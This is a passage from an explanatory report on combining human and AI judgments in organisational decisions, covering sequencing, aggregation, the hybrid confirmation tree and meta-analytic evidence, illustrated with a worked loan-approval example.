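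Confidence may explain some of this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, so a person with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. It covered only 27 people and was not planned in advance, but it suggests that asking people to commit to an answer first may do the most harm when they are confident and wrong.

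The effect on accuracy is also mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which committing first improved the joint performance of people and AI, but considers the overall effect unclear. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used the assistant from the start scored 85% on average and those who committed first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources, but neither did better than the AI alone, which scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who committed first. The assistant's tendency to repeat physicians' answers may have contributed to that gap.

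These results suggest requiring people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's when they tend to follow AI too readily. This is unlikely to help people who already ignore good advice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray study did. A firm can find out which problem it has by recording both the first and the final answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only disagreements with the AI are informative for this purpose, because someone who gives the same answer as the AI may have reached it independently.

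At the lender, the officer and the AI would disagree on 246 of the 1,000 applications. The cost would be 370 units if the officer always kept the original verdict, the same as without AI, and 280 if the officer always adopted the AI's verdict. Refusing every disputed application would reduce it to 238, because too many of them are unsound to justify the risk of approving them. An officer who had decided first could therefore do better by refusing all disputed applications than by trying to work out who was right, unless a second look at the file revealed something new.

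### What employees think of six arrangements

Jain, Garg and Khera (2022), in *Effective human–AI work design for collaborative decision-making*, asked people to imagine working with an AI or human colleague in six arrangements based on Puranam's distinctions. The two could work in parallel, the AI could go first, or the person could go first, and in each case they could do the same task or different ones. The researchers asked about trust, preferred feedback and role clarity, or how well people understood what they and their colleague were each supposed to do.

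According to Carpanese's summary, trust was lowest when a person repeated a task the AI had just done. Roles were clearest when the two worked in parallel on different tasks, and were also clear when the AI went first and the person did something different with its output. The arrangement did not affect which feedback people preferred. People did not trust an AI colleague less than a human one in any of the six arrangements.

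INSEAD Knowledge's *Better Human-AI Collaboration May Depend on Workflow Design* reports a survey about the same six arrangements. The 257 respondents were mostly ordinary employees of large Indian organisations. Trust was again lowest when the person second-guessed the AI, and almost equal in the other five arrangements. The two publications may describe overlapping data, so they may not confirm each other independently.

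This evidence suggests that employees would accept having an AI check their work at least as readily as they would accept checking an AI's work. However, Jain and colleagues expect people to feel somewhat less in control when the AI makes the final decision. The respondents also rated imaginary colleagues. Trust is not always desirable either, because a reviewer who distrusts the AI may be less comfortable but more likely to catch its mistakes.

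### The rule for the last position

*Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025, *Management Science*) models decisions that pass through several layers, each of which can correct existing errors but may also introduce new ones. Zhong shows that the layer that corrects the most errors relative to those it introduces should go last, even if another layer corrects more. Many organisations instead finish with the layer that corrects the most errors, which can be a mistake.

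The simplest version has two checkers and an answer that is wrong with probability *e*. A checker corrects a share *c* of wrong answers and spoils a share *n* of right ones. The error rate after the check is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*n* = *n* + *e*(1 − *c* − *n*).

If checker 1 goes first and checker 2 last, applying the formula twice gives

*n*₂ + (1 − *c*₂ − *n*₂)[*n*₁ + *e*(1 − *c*₁ − *n*₁)].

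Exchanging the subscripts gives the error rate for the opposite order. Both expressions contain the same term in *e*, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other, leaving

error with 2 last − error with 1 last = *c*₁*n*₂ − *c*₂*n*₁.

This is negative when *c*₂/*n*₂ is greater than *c*₁/*n*₁, so in that case checker 2 should go last. The initial error rate does not affect the best order.

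Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoice entries and 200 are wrong. A bookkeeper corrects 50% of the wrong entries and spoils 4% of the right ones, a ratio of 12.5. An AI corrects 70% and spoils 7%, a ratio of 10.

| | AI first, bookkeeper last | Bookkeeper first, AI last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong after the first check | 116 | 132 |
| Wrong after the second check | 93 (9.3%) | 100 (10.0%) |

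The bookkeeper should go last, although the AI corrects more errors and would be the better choice if the firm could use only one check. The last checker can correct new errors that the first one introduces, but nobody corrects the errors that the last checker introduces. In this order, most of the improvement comes from the AI's check, which fits Zhong's finding that the final layer need not reduce errors the most.

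The formula also implies that another check reduces errors only if the error rate before it is above *n*/(*c* + *n*), which is about 9.1% for this AI and 7.4% for the bookkeeper. If 5% of the entries were wrong at first, the AI's check would raise the error rate to about 8%.

However, the simple rule assumes that *c* and *n* stay the same in either position. If automation bias lowered the share of remaining errors that the bookkeeper corrected after the AI's check from 50% to below 44%, it would be better to put the AI last. Language models' correction rates can change in the same way when they see a person's answer. A firm should therefore measure each checker in the position it is considering for them, rather than rely on how well they check untouched work.

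In Zhong's full model, people also choose how hard to work. Those in early layers put in less effort and focus on correcting errors, while those in later layers put in more effort and focus on avoiding new ones. The tennis officials are a partial counterexample, since they went first and showed no sign of taking less care, perhaps because reversals were so public. Zhong also concludes that generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to belong in the final position, which would save costly human work but risk hallucinations (confident false statements). In the formula, a hallucination that replaces a right answer adds to *n*, and no later layer can remove it.

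### Order and accountability

For the lender, the order makes no difference to the number of mistakes if both the officer and the AI must approve a loan and their errors are independent. With the officer first, the officer refuses 120 sound applications, the AI refuses another 68, and 10 unsound ones get past both. The cost is 238 units, the same as in the AI-first sequence. This follows from the rule for the last position. Neither party can approve an application that the other has refused, so *c* is zero for sound applications and *n* is zero for unsound ones, which makes both products in the formula zero.

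The officer's workload does rise, from reading 760 files to reading all 1,000. The sequence still saves 42 units compared with the AI alone, but that is only 0.042 units per file, or $21 if a unit is worth $500. On cost alone, the lender should let the AI go first.

Accountability may justify the extra reading. The officer can explain 270 of the lender's 378 refusals when going first, compared with 138 when the AI goes first. So a person can sometimes account for more of the outcome by going first than by going last.

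Many people still want a person to make the final decision. Imai (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, suggests that society may keep important decisions with people, even when they decide less well, to hold "someone, rather than something" accountable. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that people must have final authority over crucial choices, especially where life or social justice is at stake, and must actually influence the outcome. A reviewer who approves everything would not meet the second condition. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton objects to rules that assume the person is right in every disagreement with AI, because siding with the person doesn't always lead to the best decision.

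The formula gives the number of extra mistakes this preference causes. Suppose a better AI still corrected 70% of the wrong invoice entries but spoiled only 4% of the right ones. It should then go last, because putting the bookkeeper last would lead to 8 more mistakes per 1,000 entries. Some firms would accept that to have a person answer for the accounts. The same increase would be harder to defend if the mistakes were missed diagnoses and patients bore the consequences. Where the law requires a human decision, the firm can't give it up for greater accuracy.

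A person and an AI can also share the final step. In tennis, Hawk-Eye determines whether the ball was in, but after a wrong "out" call the umpire decides whether to replay the point. A lender could likewise let the AI block a payout and leave the officer to decide whether to refuse the applicant, ask for more documents or offer a smaller loan.

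## Combining independent human and AI judgments

In an aggregated structure, which is Puranam's parallel arrangement for the same task, the person and the AI each judge every case independently. In a sequence, by contrast, the second party either sees the first's answer or judges only the cases the first let through. Aggregation takes more work, so it's worthwhile only if each party gets enough cases right that the other gets wrong.

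### Why independent errors cancel

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet explained why a jury can be more reliable than its members. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time and they err independently. The majority of a three-person jury is right whenever at least two jurors are, which happens 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time. With five jurors the majority is right 84% of the time, and with eleven, 92%. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right just 35% of the time. If ten of the eleven jurors copy the other one, the majority is right only as often as that juror.

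Estimates work in a similar way. For any set of estimates of the same quantity,

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, illustrate this with a pole 5 metres long. If two people estimate 5 and 6 metres, the average is 5.5 and its squared error is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. That is better than the two people's average squared error but worse than the person who said 5. If the estimates are 8 and 6 metres, diversity rises from 0.25 to 1, but the squared error of the average rises to 4. Both people guessed too high, so their errors had nothing to cancel against. Estimates of 4 and 6 metres would have averaged out perfectly.

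Averaging therefore always beats picking one of the two judges at random, but a firm that knows which judge is better needs a stricter test. Suppose neither judge is systematically too high or too low. Let *r* be the spread (standard deviation) of the worse judge's errors divided by that of the better judge's, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. If the better judge's spread is 1, the squared spread of the simple average is (1 + *r*² + 2*ρr*)/4. This is below 1, so that the average beats the better judge, only when

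*r*² + 2*ρr* < 3.

Suppose the lender's AI estimates self-employed applicants' monthly income with a typical error of $400. The table shows how large an officer's typical error can be before averaging the two estimates becomes less accurate than using the AI's estimate alone.

| Correlation between their errors | Highest *r* at which averaging helps | Officer's typical error at that point |
|---|---|---|
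| 0 | 1.73 | $693 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | $521 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | $443 |

An officer with a typical error of $600 has an *r* of 1.5. If the officer's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates is typically off by about $361, which is better than the AI alone. With a correlation of 0.5, it is off by $436, which is worse than the AI alone.

The lender can do better by giving the officer less weight. The best weight for the worse judge is (1 − *ρr*)/(1 + *r*² − 2*ρr*). For this officer, that is 31% if the errors are uncorrelated, which reduces the typical error to $333, and 14% if the correlation is 0.5, which reduces it to $393. The officer's estimate helps in both cases, but once *ρ* reaches 1/*r*, here 0.67, the best weight is zero.

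Choosing weights requires records of each judge's past accuracy and of how their errors move together, and those records go out of date. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes raising or lowering the weight on the AI's recommendation according to evidence of its reliability, which does not include the AI's stated confidence. In tests on synthetic data, this method did best when the AI was good, improving or fragile, but a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards a trusted reference did better when the AI was persistently poor. A firm with few records may be safer with equal weights if the two judges are about equally accurate.

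### Turning two verdicts into one

If a loan officer and an AI disagree about a loan, there is no majority, so the lender can follow the officer, follow the AI, refuse the loan or approve it. Refusing all disputed loans amounts to what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, in which both must approve, and approving them all amounts to what they call a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. The last column of the table assumes that the officer approves 60% of the unsound applications the AI approves, and that the officer's overall error rates stay the same.

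| Rule | False refusals | False approvals | Share of decisions right | Cost | Cost with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the officer | 120 | 50 | 83% | 370 | 370 |
| Follow the AI | 80 | 40 | 88% | 280 | 280 |
| Both must approve | 188 | 10 | 80.2% | 238 | 308 |
| One approval is enough | 12 | 80 | 90.8% | 412 | 342 |

The best rule depends on how much evidence each verdict provides. Before anyone reads an application, the odds that it is sound are 4 to 1. The officer's approval multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. The AI's approval multiplies them by 4.5, and its refusal by 0.125. Because a bad loan costs five times as much as a lost customer, the lender should approve only if the odds are better than 5 to 1. If only the AI approves, the odds are 4 × 4.5 × 0.2 = 3.6 to 1, and if only the officer approves, they are 1.7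 to 1. Neither is high enough, so the lender should require both approvals. If the two mistakes cost the same, the odds would only have to be better than 1 to 1, so one approval should be enough.

Weighted voting adds nothing when there are only two yes-or-no verdicts, because the one with more weight always wins. Weights become useful when there are more judges, or when the judges also say how sure they are.

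Shared errors make the strict rule worse, since more bad loans get both approvals, but they make the lenient rule better, since fewer bad loans get at least one approval. But in the last column, following the AI is better than using either rule.

This gives the lender a reason to have the officer read all 1,000 applications, even though an AI-first sequence gets the same result from 760 readings when errors are independent. In the sequence, the officer knows that the AI has approved every file they read. If that knowledge is why the officer passes 60% of the AI's mistakes, adding the other 240 files so that the officer can't tell which ones the AI approved saves 70 units. At $500 a unit, that is about $146 for each extra file.

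### When people and AI know different things

Choudhary and colleagues, including Shrestha and Puranam, ask where useful differences between human and AI errors come from. They borrow the term "ensemble" from computer science for a group of judges who all do the same prediction task and whose answers are combined by a rule. The judges can differ because they process the same information differently or because they have different information, and their theory relies mainly on the latter.

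The argument starts from universal approximation theorems, which show, roughly, that for any continuous relationship between inputs and outcomes, some neural network can reproduce it as closely as anyone likes. So with enough data and computing power, some network can predict at least as well as any person who uses the same data. A person's lasting contribution must then come from information the AI can't use, such as an applicant's manner in an interview.

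| Useful data open to both | Useful information only people have | Likely best choice | Example from Choudhary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | People | Forecasting sales of a new product |
| Yes | No | AI | Dynamic pricing |
| Yes | Yes | People and AI combined | Recruitment |

The theorems guarantee that a good enough network exists but don't provide a way to find it, so in practice a person may still improve on an imperfect model using the same data. Choudhary and colleagues accept this but consider the person's advantage unstable, because methods for finding good networks keep improving.

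They also consider what a firm should do when two people already decide together and an AI becomes available. If the two tend to make different mistakes, the firm should keep both and add the AI. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the AI can replace one of them, though not necessarily the less accurate one. Suppose the lender has two officers who trained together, and one's judgments are similar to the AI's. It may be better to pair the other officer with the AI, even if that officer has a slightly worse record.

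The theory is normative, so it describes what should work under its assumptions rather than what organisations already do. Choudhary and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could not point to widespread use of such ensembles, and they ran no experiment. They limit the theory to evaluating projects for which a firm has plenty of past data, such as hiring or choosing suppliers. This excludes one-off decisions, such as appointing a chief executive, because an AI would have too little data to learn from. Carpanese and Ariño, by contrast, recommend that people and AI work in parallel on important choices with qualitative elements. Language models make the lack of data less of a problem because they can judge a case without training on a firm's own records, but the firm would still need past outcomes to check whether their judgments beat chance.

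The theory's only requirement is that each party do at least slightly better than chance, which it correctly describes as necessary but not sufficient. The test for averages shows that a firm may need more than this. If the two judges' errors are uncorrelated and one judge's errors are twice as large as the other's, a simple average is worse than the better judge alone, however unusual the less accurate judge's information is.

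Choudhary and colleagues also give two practical conditions. The human and AI judgments must be independent, and something must combine them, such as a manager applying a set rule.

### The algorithm on the board

The best-known story of an AI voting alongside people comes from Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invested in biotechnology. In May 2014 it announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. The press release, quoted in *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014), called VITAL "an equal member of its Board of Directors". According to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, VITAL would be the sixth member and would vote on investments like the other members.

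In *Hong Kong VC firm appoints AI to Board of Directors*, the lawyer Monica Goyal objected that having a vote didn't make VITAL a director. Directors have a duty to oversee their company, and VITAL could neither do that nor take legal responsibility for it. Hong Kong law also didn't allow a program to be a director. In 2017 Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, said that VITAL had observer status and no vote, which contradicts what the firm had told reporters three years earlier.

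Even an equal vote would have given VITAL little power. If all five people voted and a simple majority decided, VITAL's vote could at most turn a three-to-two result into a tie, so its influence would have depended on how the board handled ties.

The evidence that VITAL improved decisions is just as weak. The journalist Miles Klee cited a BBC report that VITAL had approved two investments, along with the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's opinion that the vote was a gimmick. A member of the firm told Business Insider that the goal was to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker. Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom* reproduces an interview in which Kaminskiy, a partner at the firm, credits the program with saving the fund from "overhyped projects". Nobody can check that opinion, because there is no record of what the people would have chosen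 alone. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* nevertheless states as fact that VITAL was appointed to the board and saved the fund. The firm had stopped using VITAL by 2019. These accounts document an analysis tool and a successful press release, but not a working example of an aggregated structure.

### Whether people and AI make different mistakes

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people and machines judged the same cases separately. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) took 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each with four levels of noise. Then 145 people and five neural networks sorted the resulting 4,800 images into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

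Steyvers and colleagues then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. They define complementarity more strictly than usual. A mixed pair has to beat both the pair of people and the pair of networks, so a gain can't come merely from having a second judge.

The correlation between judges was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. (These figures describe the confidence underlying each answer, so they aren't directly comparable with correlations between yes-or-no errors.) Because the mixed pair's correlation was lower, a person could gain more from a slightly less accurate network than from another person. Adding a person could also improve on the results of a more accurate network. But the mixed pair outperformed the other pairs only within a fairly narrow range of accuracies.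 One network, AlexNet, was sometimes too inaccurate to be worth adding.

Confidence ratings made the combined judgments more accurate. On the noisiest images, combining the answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the people's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' confidence as well raised it to 72.2%. Correcting for the categories each side tended to confuse raised it further, to 74.8%. A lender that records only "approve" or "refuse" from its officers is therefore probably missing useful information that it could collect by also asking how confident they are.

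*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) studied open-ended diagnosis, which has tens of thousands of possible answers, compared with 16 categories in the image-sorting task. The study used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for doctors, more than 40,000 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Software matched different names for the same disease so that the answers could be compared.

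Each diagnosis then received points from every judge who listed it, equal to the judge's weight divided by the diagnosis's position on that judge's list. Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.4 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a model with a weight of 0.6 lists the clot first and heart failure second. Pneumonia scores 0.4, heart failure 0.3 (0.6/2) and the clot 0.8 (0.4/2 + 0.6), so the clot ranks first even though the physician thought pneumonia more likely.

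Groups of physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. Adding one physician made every model more accurate, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. When a model omitted the right diagnosis from its list, an individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases.

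The large number of possible answers helps explain this. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they often chose different diagnoses, so wrong answers accumulated fewer points than right ones. The models were more likely to share a wrong answer with one another than with a physician, which makes a second model a weaker check than a person. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, two judges who are both wrong have necessarily given the same answer. Agreement between a loan officer and the lender's AI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a doctor and a model on one disease out of thousands.

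Zöller and colleagues say the gains they report are probably an upper bound. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over common, straightforward ones. The study also used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians have less to add, though the study can't show how much less.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Unlike weighting schemes, the *hybrid confirmation tree* doesn't need past cases with known answers. A person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and decides the outcome. At least one person therefore reaches each final decision independently, which makes the method attractive where someone has to be accountable for the result.

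Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy. Let each person be right with probability *p*ₕ and the AI with probability *p*ₘ, and suppose all errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways: the first person and the AI are both right, the two people are right and the AI is wrong, or the first person is wrong and the other two judges are right. Adding these gives

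accuracy = *p*ₕ*p*ₘ + *p*ₕ²(1 − *p*ₘ) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₘ*p*ₕ.

The tree needs a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree, so the average number of people per case is 1 plus the probability that they disagree. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time and needs an average of 1.32 people per case. A majority vote of three people is equally accurate but needs an average of 2.32 people, even if the third votes only to break a tie, because a person casts the vote that the AI casts in the tree.

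It follows from the formula that the tree beats a single person whenever that person is better than chance and so is the AI. Beating the AI is harder, because two people who agree can outvote it. That is an improvement only if

*p*ₘ/(1 − *p*ₘ) < [*p*ₕ/(1 − *p*ₕ)]².

The tree beats the AI only when the odds that the AI is right are less than the square of the odds that a person is. If people are right 80% of the time, their odds are 4 to 1, so the tree beats any AI with odds below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. If people are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 69%. Shared errors lower these limits, since a second person who thinks like the first adds less evidence.

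Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on diagnosing skin cancer from images, two on forecasting geopolitical events, one on spotting fake videos and one on predicting rearrest. For each case, they paired recorded human judgments, added the machine's answer and worked out what the tree would have decided. In all six datasets, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrest to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer sets, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than a majority vote of 15 people.

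However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets. In five of them, people's judgments correlated more closely with one another than with the machine's, so two people who outvoted the machine had often made the same mistake. If accuracy were all that mattered, an organisation with these machines should have let them decide. The results support using the tree where law, accountability or public trust requires human judgment and the realistic alternative is several people.

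An organisation can also use the AI in a tree to adjust the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Most models produce a probability, and the organisation chooses the level at which it counts as "yes". If the lender set the level so high that the AI refused everybody, a loan would need the approval of both officers, which costs 284.5 units. If the level were so low that the AI approved everybody, one officer's approval would be enough, at a cost of 455.5 units. Settings in between give results that two officers can't achieve by changing the rule alone. Berger and colleagues reported the setting that made the tree most accurate in each set of data, which could have exaggerated its advantage, but the advantage held when they chose the setting on some cases and tested it on others.

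### The tree compared with AI advice

Most organisations that use AI for such decisions show its answer to a person, who then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with the tree on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and false headlines, and predicting rearrest.

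The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of 3.73 to 5.27. The share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 22% for judging book reviews to 49% for detecting fake hotel reviews.

The tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time.

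Both results come from what happens when the first person and the AI disagree.

| In a dispute | Person who sees the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right: share who side with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong: share who reject its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that radiologists neglected AI advice. When the AI was right, the second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with it twice as often as people who had already formed an opinion. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers less than half the time, presumably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

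On these figures, the tree gains 37 points in disputes where the AI is right and loses 33 points where it is wrong, so it does better than advice if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disputes. In the ten datasets, the AI was right in roughly 62%. If an organisation's AI has started to fail, perhaps because its customers have changed, that share could fall below 47%. The organisation would then do better with advice, because people who stubbornly ignore the AI would avoid some of its mistakes.

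The accuracy of advice has almost the same formula as that of the tree. If people follow correct advice in a share *h* of disputes and wrong advice in a share *f*, their accuracy is

*p*ₕ*p*ₘ + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₘ)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₘ*h*.

Replacing *h* with *p*ₕ and *f* with 1 − *p*ₕ turns this into the formula for the tree. The result with advice depends on how well a person can tell good advice from bad, while the result with the tree depends on how well a colleague can judge the case. Berger and colleagues found that people were not good enough at telling good advice from bad and were also too reluctant to take advice.

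Explanations didn't remove the tree's advantage. Four of the ten sets included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice. The tree was clearly more accurate in 11, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. All three conditions in which it was worse used the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With those accuracies, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70%, because people who are almost guessing break the ties. Both people and the AI were better than chance, which is the minimum condition in Choudhary and colleagues' theory, so meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that the tree will do better. People could have matched or beaten the tree on this task by accepting the AI's advice more often.

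The tree's performance depends heavily on who breaks the ties. In the five sets where the same people had judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided the people into high, middle and low performers. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the tree beat advice by 17 points for low performers, 9.7 for middle performers and 5.6 for high performers. With a low performer as tiebreaker, it did about 1 to 3 points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgments and senior doctors settle only the disputes, which would also take less of the senior doctors' time.

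These comparisons have two important weaknesses. In both studies, Berger and colleagues simulated the tree from judgments that people had made for other purposes. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed and might take more care, or might ask the first person's opinion and so lose their independence. The tree also uses more human work than giving AI advice to one person, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person. The study doesn't compare it with giving AI advice to two people. The results justify a trial, but an organisation shouldn't count on gaining 4.45 points.

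### The tree at the lender

Suppose the lender uses a tree with two equally able officers whose errors are independent. The first officer and the AI both judge all 1,000 applications and disagree on 246, of which 176 are sound. The second officer reads all 246. The table compares the result with other structures under the same assumptions.

| Structure | Readings by officers | False refusals | False approvals | Cost |
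|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 80 | 40 | 280 |
| Officer and AI must both approve | 1,000 | 188 | 10 | 238 |
| Split by case | 300 | 50 | 33 | 215 |
| Majority of three officers | 2,279 | 48.6 | 31.3 | 205 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 1,246 | 38.4 | 27.5 | 176 |

The tree has the lowest cost before officers' pay is counted. It saves 39 units compared with the split by case but needs 946 more readings, so at $500 a unit it is the better choice only if a reading costs less than about $21. If the lender already has an officer judging every application, adding the second officer saves 62 units compared with refusing all disputed loans. This takes 246 readings, so the saving is about $126 a reading.

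The second officer's reading is worth more when the AI approves a loan and the first officer refuses it. In these 138 disputes, the odds that the loan is sound are 3.6 to 1, and the second officer's approval raises them to about 12 to 1, well above the 5 to 1 that the lender needs. In the other 108 disputes, the AI refuses and the first officer approves. The odds there are 1.7 to 1, and the second officer's approval raises them only to 5.8 to 1. Each reading is worth about $197 in the first group and $36 in the second. If a reading costs $50, the lender should therefore refuse whenever the AI does and use the second officer only when the AI approves and the first officer refuses.

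The figure of 176 units also depends on the officers and the AI making different mistakes. Suppose each officer approves 60% of the 40 unsound applications that the AI approves, and about 16% of the other 160. Each officer still approves 25% of unsound applications overall, but the tree now approves about 38 of them instead of 27.5, and its cost rises to about 228 units. That is still better than the AI alone, as long as the two officers don't also share their remaining errors. If they always gave the same verdict, the second would side with the first whenever the first disagreed with the AI, so the tree would decide exactly as one officer would, at a cost of 370 units.

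Shared errors can also make the tree look more efficient to a manager who tracks only the workload. When the officers repeat more of the AI's mistakes, they disagree with it less often, and the number of second readings falls from 246 to 218.

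## How far experiments support matching structure to task

The advice to match structure to task depends on three claims: that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, that some structures do better than others on the same task, and that features of the task predict which structure will do best. Experiments have found that some combinations do better than either party alone on some tasks, and that there are clear differences between structures. There is very little evidence that the five features of the 2019 framework predict those differences.

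### Combinations against the better party

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which provided 370 results. To compare results across tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.2 is a difference of 2 points.

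| Comparison | Average *g* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when the task was deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when the task was creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

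Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone but slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favour of studies in which AI helped. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two. Results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average difference of −0.23 in that comparison is a poor forecast for any particular bank or hospital.

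The average mainly describes one structure, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in an AI-first sequence. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their four results averaged 0.22 relative to the better party alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The meta-analysis hardly covers aggregated structures, so it can't be evidence against them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that gains over both parties are well documented when a statistical rule combines independent judgments.

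In this research, deciding means choosing from a fixed set of options, while creating means producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be zero, although the difference between creating and deciding is statistically clear. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people contribute the idea and AI fills in the routine parts. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro adds that generative AI lets people repeatedly draft, edit and rework something.

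This contrast between creating and deciding is of limited use for choosing a decision structure. Choosing which business plan to fund is a decision, while writing the plan is creative work. Scores for the finished product may also miss effects within the team. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on generative AI and teamwork, suggests that AI changes how expertise appears within a team as well as how the team performs.

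### Why advice from a strong AI can be wasted

The largest difference in the table is between its last two rows. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

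The figures support this explanation. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, people ended up right in about 86% of the cases where the two would have disagreed about a bird. They would have been right in only 61% of these cases if they had always kept their own answer. For hotel reviews, people ended up right in about 60% of such cases, but would have been right in 69% if they had always followed the AI.

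Even people who are equally good at judging advice in both situations can gain from a weak AI and lose to a strong one. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, study when AI should replace people and when it should advise them. Let *R* be the odds that the AI is right divided by the odds that the person is right. As before, *h* and *f* are the shares of disputes in which people accept correct and wrong advice. The proofs by Fügener and colleagues imply that, with independent errors, a person with AI advice beats both parties only when

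*f*/*h* < *R* < (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*).

The advice does more harm than good below the lower limit, and above the upper limit the person rejects so much of it that the AI would do better alone.

In the ten datasets that compared advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, people accepted the AI's advice in 34% of disputes where it was right and 20% of disputes where it was wrong. At those rates, the limits are 0.59 and 1.21. The loan AI is right 88% of the time and the officer 83%, so *R* is 1.5, above the upper limit. An officer who accepted advice at those rates would be right 86% of the time, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the officer would have to accept at least 47% of its correct advice in disputes while still accepting only 20% of its wrong advice.

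### What the averages leave out

One reviewer objected to the whole comparison in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. The reviewer wrote that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

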